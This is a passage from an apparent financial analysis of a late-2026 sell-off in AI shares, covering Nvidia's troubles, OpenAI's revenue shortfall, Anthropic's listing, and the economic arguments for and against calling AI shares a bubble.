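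Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on Thursday 3 December. According to PBS News, he apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that he defended Nvidia's compliance with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, but lawmakers indicated that their investigation would continue. Nvidia's shares fell again that day, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Snaps Winning Streak as Salesforce, Nvidia Tumble*, but the Nasdaq rose 0.34%, which suggests that the hearing did not put investors off AI shares in general.

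Friday 4 December was much worse. The Nasdaq fell 2.37%, and the S&P 500 lost its whole gain for the week, ending 0.42 points lower than on 27 November. Two reports about AI companies contributed.

Semafor reported that Nvidia was expected to miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the SEC. A late filing does not mean that the accounts are wrong, but investors already knew the SEC was examining them. Nvidia's shares fell 7.81%.

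The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.) Revenue had hardly changed in two months, after a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. In Tokyo, shares of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15% before ending up down 7% within the same day, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

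The OpenAI report was probably the more important of the two for the wider market. AMD fell 8.02% and Broadcom 7.82%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Both fell as much as Nvidia, although neither had a late filing. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, dropped to its lowest price in more than three years. Oracle may already have the money for construction, but it still needs OpenAI to pay for the finished capacity.

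Unlike the selling on 20 November, this fall was largely confined to technology stocks. More members of the S&P 500 rose than fell. The technology sector lost a little over 3.8%, and because it made up 38.2% of the index in mid-November, that loss accounts for almost all of the index's 1.47% decline. Higher interest rates cannot explain the fall, because the 10-year yield dropped from 5.08% to 5.02% after a weak jobs report.

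### Loans, listings and data-centre plans

By 4 December the fall had done little visible damage to AI companies' fundraising. The clearest repricing was the higher yield on SpaceX's debt. That yield was already known at midday on 20 November, so the afternoon's losses did not cause it. SpaceX completed that financing and arranged another.

In their second week of trading, Anthropic's shares briefly fell below the $83 offer price, then rose 11% on 27 November to $91.88. That gain implies a close of about $83 on Wednesday 25 November, so buyers in the offering had almost no profit at that point. Other companies planning to sell shares could see this as a reason to set a lower price. The Brussels Times reported that OpenAI was still preparing for a possible listing in 2027.

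Companies could also still pay for large acquisitions with their own shares. On 23 November the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike agreed to buy its competitor Zscaler for about $44 billion in stock. CrowdStrike's shares fell 8.9% that day, but investors often sell the buyer's shares when such deals are announced.

The rebound reassured shareholders more than it did lenders to the weakest builders. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record on 25 November, two days after the company's shares jumped 22%. Huang's return made the leadership of CoreWeave's main supplier more certain but did not reduce CoreWeave's interest payments. The company's shares were down another 12% an hour before the close on 4 December.

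The largest data center builders had not announced cuts to their plans in response to the fall. Oracle wrote that its campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete and that Shackelford, its next site of about a gigawatt, had all its permits. It expected Nvidia's newest systems there within weeks. In the same statement, it called any reports to the contrary "incorrect and wrong", though it had an obvious interest in reassuring investors.

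Barclays expected the risks to make the buildout "slower and more selective rather than derail it", according to Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). Two weeks is too short to test that forecast, because companies usually revise their spending plans when they report quarterly results, and most of the hyperscalers were not due to report until late January.

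### Household wealth and spending

Many Americans own these shares through retirement funds that track the S&P 500. Before fees and dividends, someone with $100,000 in such a fund on 13 November had about $91,400 a week later and about $96,500 on both 27 November and 4 December. Monthly statements would not have shown the full drop.

The effect on national spending was probably small. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth about $60 trillion on 13 November and had lost 3.5% of that, or $2.1 trillion, by 4 December. If American households owned all of these shares and cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $63 billion less, or 0.3% of the more than $20 trillion they spend in a year. The true figure should be lower because foreigners and institutions own many of the shares.

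KSL reported that US growth depended largely on technology companies' spending on AI and purchases by upper-income households. Averages understate the risk that a deeper and longer fall in AI shares would reduce both at once, since richer households own most of the shares.

Surveys give only limited evidence of how people reacted. The University of Michigan's November survey of American households ended on 16 November, too early to measure the reaction to the Nasdaq's worst week since 2020. Respondents with the largest stock holdings reported worse finances, which Joanne Hsu, the survey's director, linked to "AI-related agitation in stock markets", Lichtenberg reported.

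The preliminary December survey, published on 4 December, was the first after the fall and suggested that confidence was still improving. Households expected inflation of 3.5% over the next year, down from 3.7% in November. Confidence had plunged earlier in the year because the war with Iran made fuel expensive, so the recovery probably reflects fuel prices more than share prices. Large shareholders could also be gloomier than the overall figure suggests, because they are a minority of households.

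Shops reported no sudden drop in demand. The cosmetics chain Ulta Beauty raised its full-year revenue and profit forecasts, which cover the Christmas season, and the grocer Kroger raised its profit forecast. Their latest results mostly covered the weeks before the fall, but both companies made their forecasts after it.

The jobs report of 4 December showed a net loss of 6,000 jobs in November, while economists had expected a gain of 85,000 to 90,000. This is poor evidence of damage from the sell-off, because the government counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and for most workers that period ended before 20 November.

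## Did the fall show that AI shares had been overpriced?

The fall alone cannot show that AI shares had been overpriced. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's profit rose, but investors sharply cut what they would pay for each dollar of it. They may have been paying too much in October, as people who saw a bubble argued, or too little in November, which is roughly what commentators meant when they blamed sentiment. Both prices may also have been reasonable, given what investors knew on each date.

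### What a fall in price can show

A share's price depends on many possible futures, most of which never happen. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a conversation recorded on 12 November, the economist Jason Furman said that Anthropic does not need a very high chance of "taking over everything in the world" to justify its valuation.

Suppose Anthropic has a 5% chance of becoming worth $30 trillion and otherwise ends up worth nothing. The average outcome is $1.5 trillion, slightly more than the $1.414 trillion valuation at which it sold its shares. In 19 cases out of 20, the buyers lose everything and the price looks absurd, although it was fair when they paid it. If the chance drops from 5% to 4%, the fair value falls by a fifth, and few people could say with confidence whether the chance is 4% or 5%.

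A fall followed by a quick rebound is slightly better evidence of mispricing than a fall alone. The Nasdaq lost 5.28% on Friday 20 November and gained 6.51% the following Monday. News of Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia explains only part of that gain. Prices were therefore probably somewhat wrong at Friday's close, Monday's close or both, but the rebound does not show which.

### Large moves without matching news

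If prices moved only on news about profits and interest rates, major news would explain every large fall. David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers tested this in *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989) by comparing monthly share returns with surprises in output, inflation, interest rates and other economic figures. The surprises explained no more than about a third of the variation in returns.

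They also listed the 50 largest daily moves in the S&P index since the Second World War, with the explanation the New York Times had printed for each. For many of these days they could find no news important enough to account for the move. When the index lost 20% on 19 October 1987, for example, the newspaper cited worries about the dollar and the trade deficit that investors had had for months. Important political and military events moved the market by only about 1.5% on average, compared with 0.6% on an ordinary day.

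Investors may still have acted rationally. They may have reacted to information that no newspaper reported, or changed their minds about how much return they wanted for taking risks. Some may have learned from the selling that other investors were more worried than they had thought.

The finding is still a reason for caution about explanations of the November fall. Reporters had plenty of bad news to cite on the 20th, but most of it came out after Asian markets had fallen by about 5%. A list of bad news published after the close shows only what could have moved prices, and reporters could compile one on most days.

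### Can anyone recognise a bubble in advance?

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics for work on share prices, defines a bubble as a strong price rise that implies a predictable strong fall. He argues that nobody has reliably shown that such falls are predictable. People remember the warnings that came before a crash and forget those that came before further gains.

Furman gave the example of his own judgment in April 2017 that Tesla's shares were a bubble. He thought so because the company was worth more than Ford or General Motors but made fewer than 100,000 cars a year, compared with their roughly 10 million. Tesla's shares have since risen by about 2,000%, so even a collapse now would not make his judgment right.

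Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You answered Fama in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled within two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by at least 40% within two years. The chance of such a crash was about a fifth after a rise of 50%, about half after a rise of 100% and about four fifths after a rise of 150%.

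Fama was right, however, that average returns after these sharp rises were not unusually low. The industries that did not crash often kept rising, so someone who bought after every such rise would have suffered many crashes without doing badly overall. The three economists could do better than this by looking at other signs that were more common before crashes, such as unusually volatile prices and companies selling many new shares.

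The study gives only a rough idea of the risk for AI shares. According to Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, seven companies had more than tripled in value since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while the rest of the market had risen by about half. If those gains were spread evenly over four years, the seven companies would have risen about 73% in two years, some 50 percentage points more than other shares. At that pace, the chance of a crash would be closer to a fifth than a half. The risk was probably higher for parts of the group, because memory makers had risen much faster and AI companies were selling many new shares.

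### Did profits fall, or what investors paid for them?

A share's price is the company's earnings per share times the multiple that investors pay for them:

price = earnings per share × multiple

If a share's price falls, its earnings, its price-to-earnings multiple, or both have fallen. *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings* (Phillips, 2026) gives enough figures to work out how much each changed for Nvidia. The October price and earnings in the table are calculated from the 48% fall and the multiple of 34.

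| Nvidia | 6 October | 20 November | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share price | about $241 | $125.53 | −48% |
| Earnings per share, last four reported quarters | about $7.10 | $8.39 | +18% |
| Multiple | 34 | 15 | −56% |

Past earnings rose because the strong quarter to October replaced a weaker one from the year before. The price-to-earnings multiple therefore fell by a larger percentage than the price, to its lowest since at least 2014. Its median since 2014 was 45.

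Investors care more about future earnings, and the fall in Nvidia's share price also came from a lower multiple of those earnings. Nvidia traded at 13 times expected earnings in early November, according to *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap* (Duprey, 2026), and at 8.2 times by 20 November. Dividing the share price by the multiple on each date gives expected earnings of about $14.40 a share in early November and about $15.30 two weeks later. The two sources may not use exactly the same forecasts, but there is no sign that analysts cut theirs.

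For technology companies as a group, much of the decline in share prices relative to expected earnings came before the sell-off. Keith Lerner of the investment firm Truist Wealth calculated that the S&P 500's technology sector traded at 32 times expected earnings at its high in October 2025 and about 17 times in early November 2026, according to 金融界's *科技股估值9年来首次比大盘“便宜* (2026). The S&P 500 as a whole traded at 18 times. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026) also reported that the sector had last been cheaper than the index in 2017.

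If technology shares fell 15% to 20% between the record and early November, and forecasts did not change, the sector's multiple on 6 October was only 20 or 21. Share prices had risen during the year, but profit forecasts had risen much faster. Yardeni (2026) made the same observation in *Tech Is Top Dog Again As Investors Conclude It Is Cheap* two weeks before the record, but warned that it depended on analysts' "exuberant" expectations.

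The same arithmetic applies to the Nasdaq 100, which fell about 20% between its record high and 20 November. If forecasts for its members' profits stayed the same, its multiple also fell by about 20%. If the forecasts rose by 5%, the multiple fell by about 24%.

### What a multiple of 8.2 implies

A low multiple can mean that a share is cheap or that investors do not believe the forecast. Analysts forecast that Nvidia would earn $15.30 a share, about 80% more than it had earned in the last four quarters and about 40% more than it would earn by repeating its October quarter four times. If profit held steady at the October quarter's level, the shares were trading at nearly 12 times expected earnings.

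The formula for steady growth, 1 ÷ (r − g), gives the multiple of profits implied by a discount rate r and a growth rate g, and it shows how pessimistic investors had become. At a discount rate of 9%, a multiple of 13 implies that profits grow by about 1% a year forever, while a multiple of 8.2 implies that they shrink by about 3% a year.

Phillips calculated that someone who bought Nvidia at $125.53 would earn 10% a year until 2031 if the company's profit grew by only 7.9% in total and investors then paid 20 times earnings. Investors rarely pay that much for a company that has stopped growing. If they paid 10 times earnings, Nvidia's profit would have to more than double for the buyer to earn the same return.

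Of the eight large companies that Phillips compared, only Micron, a memory maker, had a lower multiple of expected earnings than Nvidia. Memory makers' shares often look cheapest near the top of a boom, because investors expect the next glut to cut profits. On 20 November investors were valuing Nvidia in much the same way, as if they expected its profits to fall too.

### The case for a fair repricing

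Richard Saperstein attributed the repricing to slower data-centre building, scarcer funding and weaker growth in technology profits, and good evidence supports his explanation. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Borrowing varies a lot from month to month, but that variation alone can't easily explain an 80% drop.

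Even optimistic forecasts of spending support Saperstein on growth. Morgan Stanley expected American hyperscalers to invest $1.7 trillion in 2027 and $1.8 trillion in 2028, according to 樊 (2026), in *堪比互联网泡沫破灭和金融危机！美国科技股市盈率暴跌42%*. The bank did not think the Democrats' victories would stop construction, and it advised investors to hold as many shares as they could. But its forecast for 2028 was only 6% higher than its forecast for 2027. Nvidia's revenue had just doubled in a year, and the company could not keep doubling its sales to customers whose spending grew that slowly.

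A high multiple depends on expected growth, so investors can reasonably lower it years before profits stop rising. In the formula above, lowering long-run growth by a few percentage points is enough to halve a share's price. This sensitivity also weakens the argument, because nobody can measure what investors believe about growth in the 2030s, and almost any fall would be consistent with some change in those beliefs.

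The timing fits less well. Scarcer funding and likely delays had been public since October or the first week of November, and forecasters expected only small delays. If investors had been carefully reassessing those facts, the Nasdaq should not have fallen 10% in the third week of November and then regained more than half of that loss on one Monday.

Profit forecasts over the coming quarters will help show whether AI shares had been overpriced. Lerner and a colleague at Truist wrote that investors were already preparing for analysts to cut their forecasts. Such cuts would make Saperstein's case much stronger. Without them, technology shares could rebound sharply, as the two strategists expected.

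### The case for a swing in sentiment

Lichtenberg reported that Chris Larkin of E*Trade blamed the fall on sentiment and that Binky Chadha of Deutsche Bank said growth and earnings remained strong. David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management thought a technology correction had been overdue. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services thought the fall might be a correction within a bull market.

The profit figures support them. Nvidia's earnings had risen, and most companies outside AI were doing well. The equal-weight S&P 500 reached a record on 4 November, the day before the first large fall, according to *九年来首次！美股科技股迈入“比大盘便宜”时代* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The index ended that week within about 1% of where it began. Nvidia's 31% jump on 23 November also fits this view.

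By 20 November the decline had spread well beyond AI. 凤凰网 reported that Massimo Santicchia, who manages American shares at the investment firm Procyon, said this was more than a valuation adjustment and that investors were avoiding risk generally. Such broad caution could come from a change of mood, though higher interest rates and weak housing also gave investors reasons to be cautious.

But sentiment can also push prices up. If a change of mood could take 10% off the Nasdaq in a week without much change in the companies, an earlier one could have added 10% on the way to the October record. Larkin and Chadha may be right that the selling was emotional, but the October price may still have been too high. Kelly came close to admitting this by using the word "overdue".

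Past rebounds are weaker support than they seem. Truist counted six earlier falls of more than 10% in technology shares during the current bull market, followed by an average rebound of 47%. But because the bull market was still running, the count could include only falls that had not ended it. Someone making the same count in early 2000 would also have found only rebounds.

Other historical patterns don't settle the question either. Phillips (2026) wrote in *The Nasdaq-100 Is Doing Something It Did Only in 2000 and 2018* that by 17 November a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 10% from a record three times in one year. The index set a new record within months of the 2018 falls, but after the 2000 falls it went on to lose more than four fifths of its peak value.

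### The case for a bubble

Dean Baker, an economist who had long argued that AI shares were in a bubble, called November's losses "a good beginning". In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), published on the day of the fall, he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic together would need more than $1 trillion in annual revenue to be profitable and are very unlikely to get it.

The argument depends on the price of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic charge as much as $40 for a million tokens of output from their best models (a token is about three quarters of a word). Chinese companies let anyone download models that Baker says handle most tasks at around 1% of that price. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheap models, at 50 cents per million tokens. But to earn $500 billion a year at that price, they would have to sell a billion billion tokens, enough text for about 75 trillion 20-page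 papers.

A separate calculation gives a similar figure for the revenue. Suppose buyers in Anthropic's share sale want a return of 10% a year until 2031, investors then pay 20 times profit, and the company keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit:

value needed in 2031 = $1.414 trillion × 1.1⁵ ≈ $2.28 trillion

profit needed = $2.28 trillion ÷ 20 ≈ $114 billion

revenue needed = $114 billion ÷ 0.25 ≈ $455 billion

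Two companies of that size would need about $900 billion between them, close to Baker's trillion. OpenAI's annual revenue was still only about $50 billion. But Nvidia's profit in a single quarter was more than half of that $114 billion, so a company that dominates its market can earn that much.

Baker overstates the case in writing that almost no one has any use for the most advanced models. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve found the opposite trend in spending. They wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and now made up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The comparison with 20-page papers also makes the required demand look more absurd than it is, because AI programs that write and test software can process huge numbers of tokens that no person reads.

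Paul Krugman, who won the 2008 Nobel prize in economics, reached the same verdict as Baker with less confidence. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) relies on the ratio of the stock market's total value to annual GDP, which at the end of September was well above its level at the peak of the dot-com boom. Faster growth, or a shift of income from workers to shareholders, could justify a high ratio. But today's AI companies would also have to be the ones that collect the profits, and Krugman doubts they will, because they face growing competition.

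Jared Bernstein, who led President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, told Krugman that AI was "probably a bubble". He and his co-author Ryan Cummings compared what the companies were spending with what they could plausibly earn. Morgan Stanley's forecast of $3.5 trillion in spending on equipment and buildings for 2027 and 2028 illustrates the gap. If these assets last five years on average, hyperscalers need to earn about $700 billion a year from them, after running costs, to recover the money. The gap is smaller than this calculation implies, because buildings last longer than five years and companies such as Meta and Alphabet use much of the capacity for their own advertising and search.

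Bernstein's timing illustrates Fama's objection. He and Cummings first published their warning in October 2025, and the Nasdaq then rose by more than a fifth to its record a year later. A reader who sold on their advice missed that gain, but the index had lost nearly all of it by the close on 20 November 2026. Baker also wrote in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (2026) that nobody can predict when a bubble will burst.

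### How prices compared with March 2000

AI shares were much cheaper relative to profits in October 2026 than internet and telecom shares were in March 2000. Cisco, which sold network equipment for the internet, was worth more than $500 billion in March 2000, around 200 times the $2.7 billion it earned in the year to July 2000. Nvidia was worth 34 times its earnings when its share price hit its record. The S&P 500's technology sector traded at roughly 50 times expected earnings in 2000 and about 20 times in October 2026.

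Relative to GDP, the whole American stock market was more expensive than in March 2000. Baker put the value of American shares at about $80 trillion in early November. Furman put data-centre investment at $840 billion, or about 2.5% of GDP, which implies a GDP of roughly $34 trillion. Shares were therefore worth 2.4 times GDP, compared with about 1.4 times in March 2000. The S&P 500 fell by almost 9% from early November to the 20th, which brings the ratio down only to about 2.2.

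The two comparisons disagree because profits are now much larger relative to the economy:

market value ÷ GDP = (market value ÷ profits) × (profits ÷ GDP)

In 2000 the S&P 500 traded at about 25 times expected earnings, and in early November 2026 at about 18. The ratio of the index's value to GDP has therefore risen since 2000 only because expected profits have more than doubled relative to GDP. Some of those profits come from other countries, and many are unrelated to AI. But whether shares were overpriced depends largely on whether profits can stay this high.

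The worry about AI suppliers is that their customers are paying them with money from investors and lenders. If that money stops, the suppliers' profits will stop too, and a share price of 15 times earnings will turn out to have been based on temporary earnings. Similarly, bank shares looked cheap relative to earnings in 2007, just before losses on mortgages wiped out years of profits.

Cisco was well run, but many of its customers were telecom firms that had borrowed heavily to build networks. When lenders withdrew, Cisco went from a profit of $2.7 billion to a loss of $1.0 billion in one year. The hyperscalers that buy from Nvidia are in a much better position than those firms were, but Nvidia's sales to neoclouds resemble Cisco's sales to the telecom firms.

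The path AI shares will follow is hard to predict from the size of the fall so far. Krugman pointed out that the dot-com shares' first decline was about as large as the one in autumn 2026, and that a calmer period came before the rest of the losses. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026), published just before the market reopened on 23 November, also allowed for a partial recovery. The rebound is therefore consistent with Krugman and Baker's view, but a fair number of other outcomes would be too.

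### How much the economy depends on the boom

Larkin's case depends on a sound economy, which AI spending helps keep growing. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of American GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That is a larger share of the economy than railroads, highways or telecom networks took when they were built.

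Yet Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, found that the data-centre buildout had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre investment had kept to its earlier trend. The extra investment amounted to 1.3% of GDP, but companies had imported about three quarters of it, mainly computers, and imported equipment adds to production in Taiwan or South Korea, not in the United States.

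The rise in share prices had added about the same amount by increasing consumer spending. Together, the two effects had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

The model predicts that if the building stopped and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman writes that this would be "nothing resembling a recession". The Federal Reserve could also respond by cutting interest rates, which would help housing and other construction that high rates have held back. Outside data centres and power, construction of commercial buildings and factories had fallen by 13% in a year.

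These results support Larkin's claim that the economy could cope with the fall. But they come from one model, and Furman himself questions whether a bust would be the boom in reverse. One reason to doubt it is that a bust can cause defaults, which have no equivalent in a boom. A neocloud that fails can damage its lenders, landlord and chip supplier at once. Other private investment has also shrunk as a share of GDP, so there is less of it to support the economy if AI spending drops.

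### Doubt about AI or about who will profit from it

Investors can think AI works well and still sell shares in the companies that make it. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management did not doubt that AI would transform the world, but he said on 5 November that this "doesn't mean every AI-related stock is currently priced appropriately", The Straits Times reported. Parekh similarly described Wall Street as worried in October that money was becoming scarcer and more expensive to borrow, and that revenue would take longer to arrive than borrowers had assumed.

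Most people who saw a bubble also held this view. Bernstein expected AI to raise productivity, perhaps greatly. Baker mainly argues that good AI has become too cheap to support companies worth trillions. Furman compared the newest models to cars that go 1,000 miles an hour instead of 200, which helps racing drivers but not most other people. He also noted that customers can switch easily. If someone asks Anthropic's Claude how to save money, he said, it will suggest ChatGPT and help them move their files.

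Baker wrote that China's index of AI and technology shares had lost 40% before the American sell-off, even as Chinese models took a growing share of the world market. Low prices for models attract customers but disappoint shareholders.

Share prices in New York also suggest that investors still thought AI was useful. The steepest losses since October were among data-centre builders and their suppliers, not among companies such as AppLovin that earn money by using AI. If investors had decided that AI did not work, they should also have bought companies whose products it threatens to replace, yet Salesforce and ServiceNow fell steeply on 17 November. Morgan Stanley's advice for 2027 was to buy companies that adopt AI, which makes sense only if the technology is useful.

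Some evidence also casts doubt on the benefits. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects on productivity so far, and most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. In October, *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026) reported that businesses' spending on tokens was levelling out, according to data from Ramp, which manages corporate expenses. That would hurt OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, but customers were not necessarily losing interest. If the price of a token halves and a business spends the same amount, it is using twice as many tokens.
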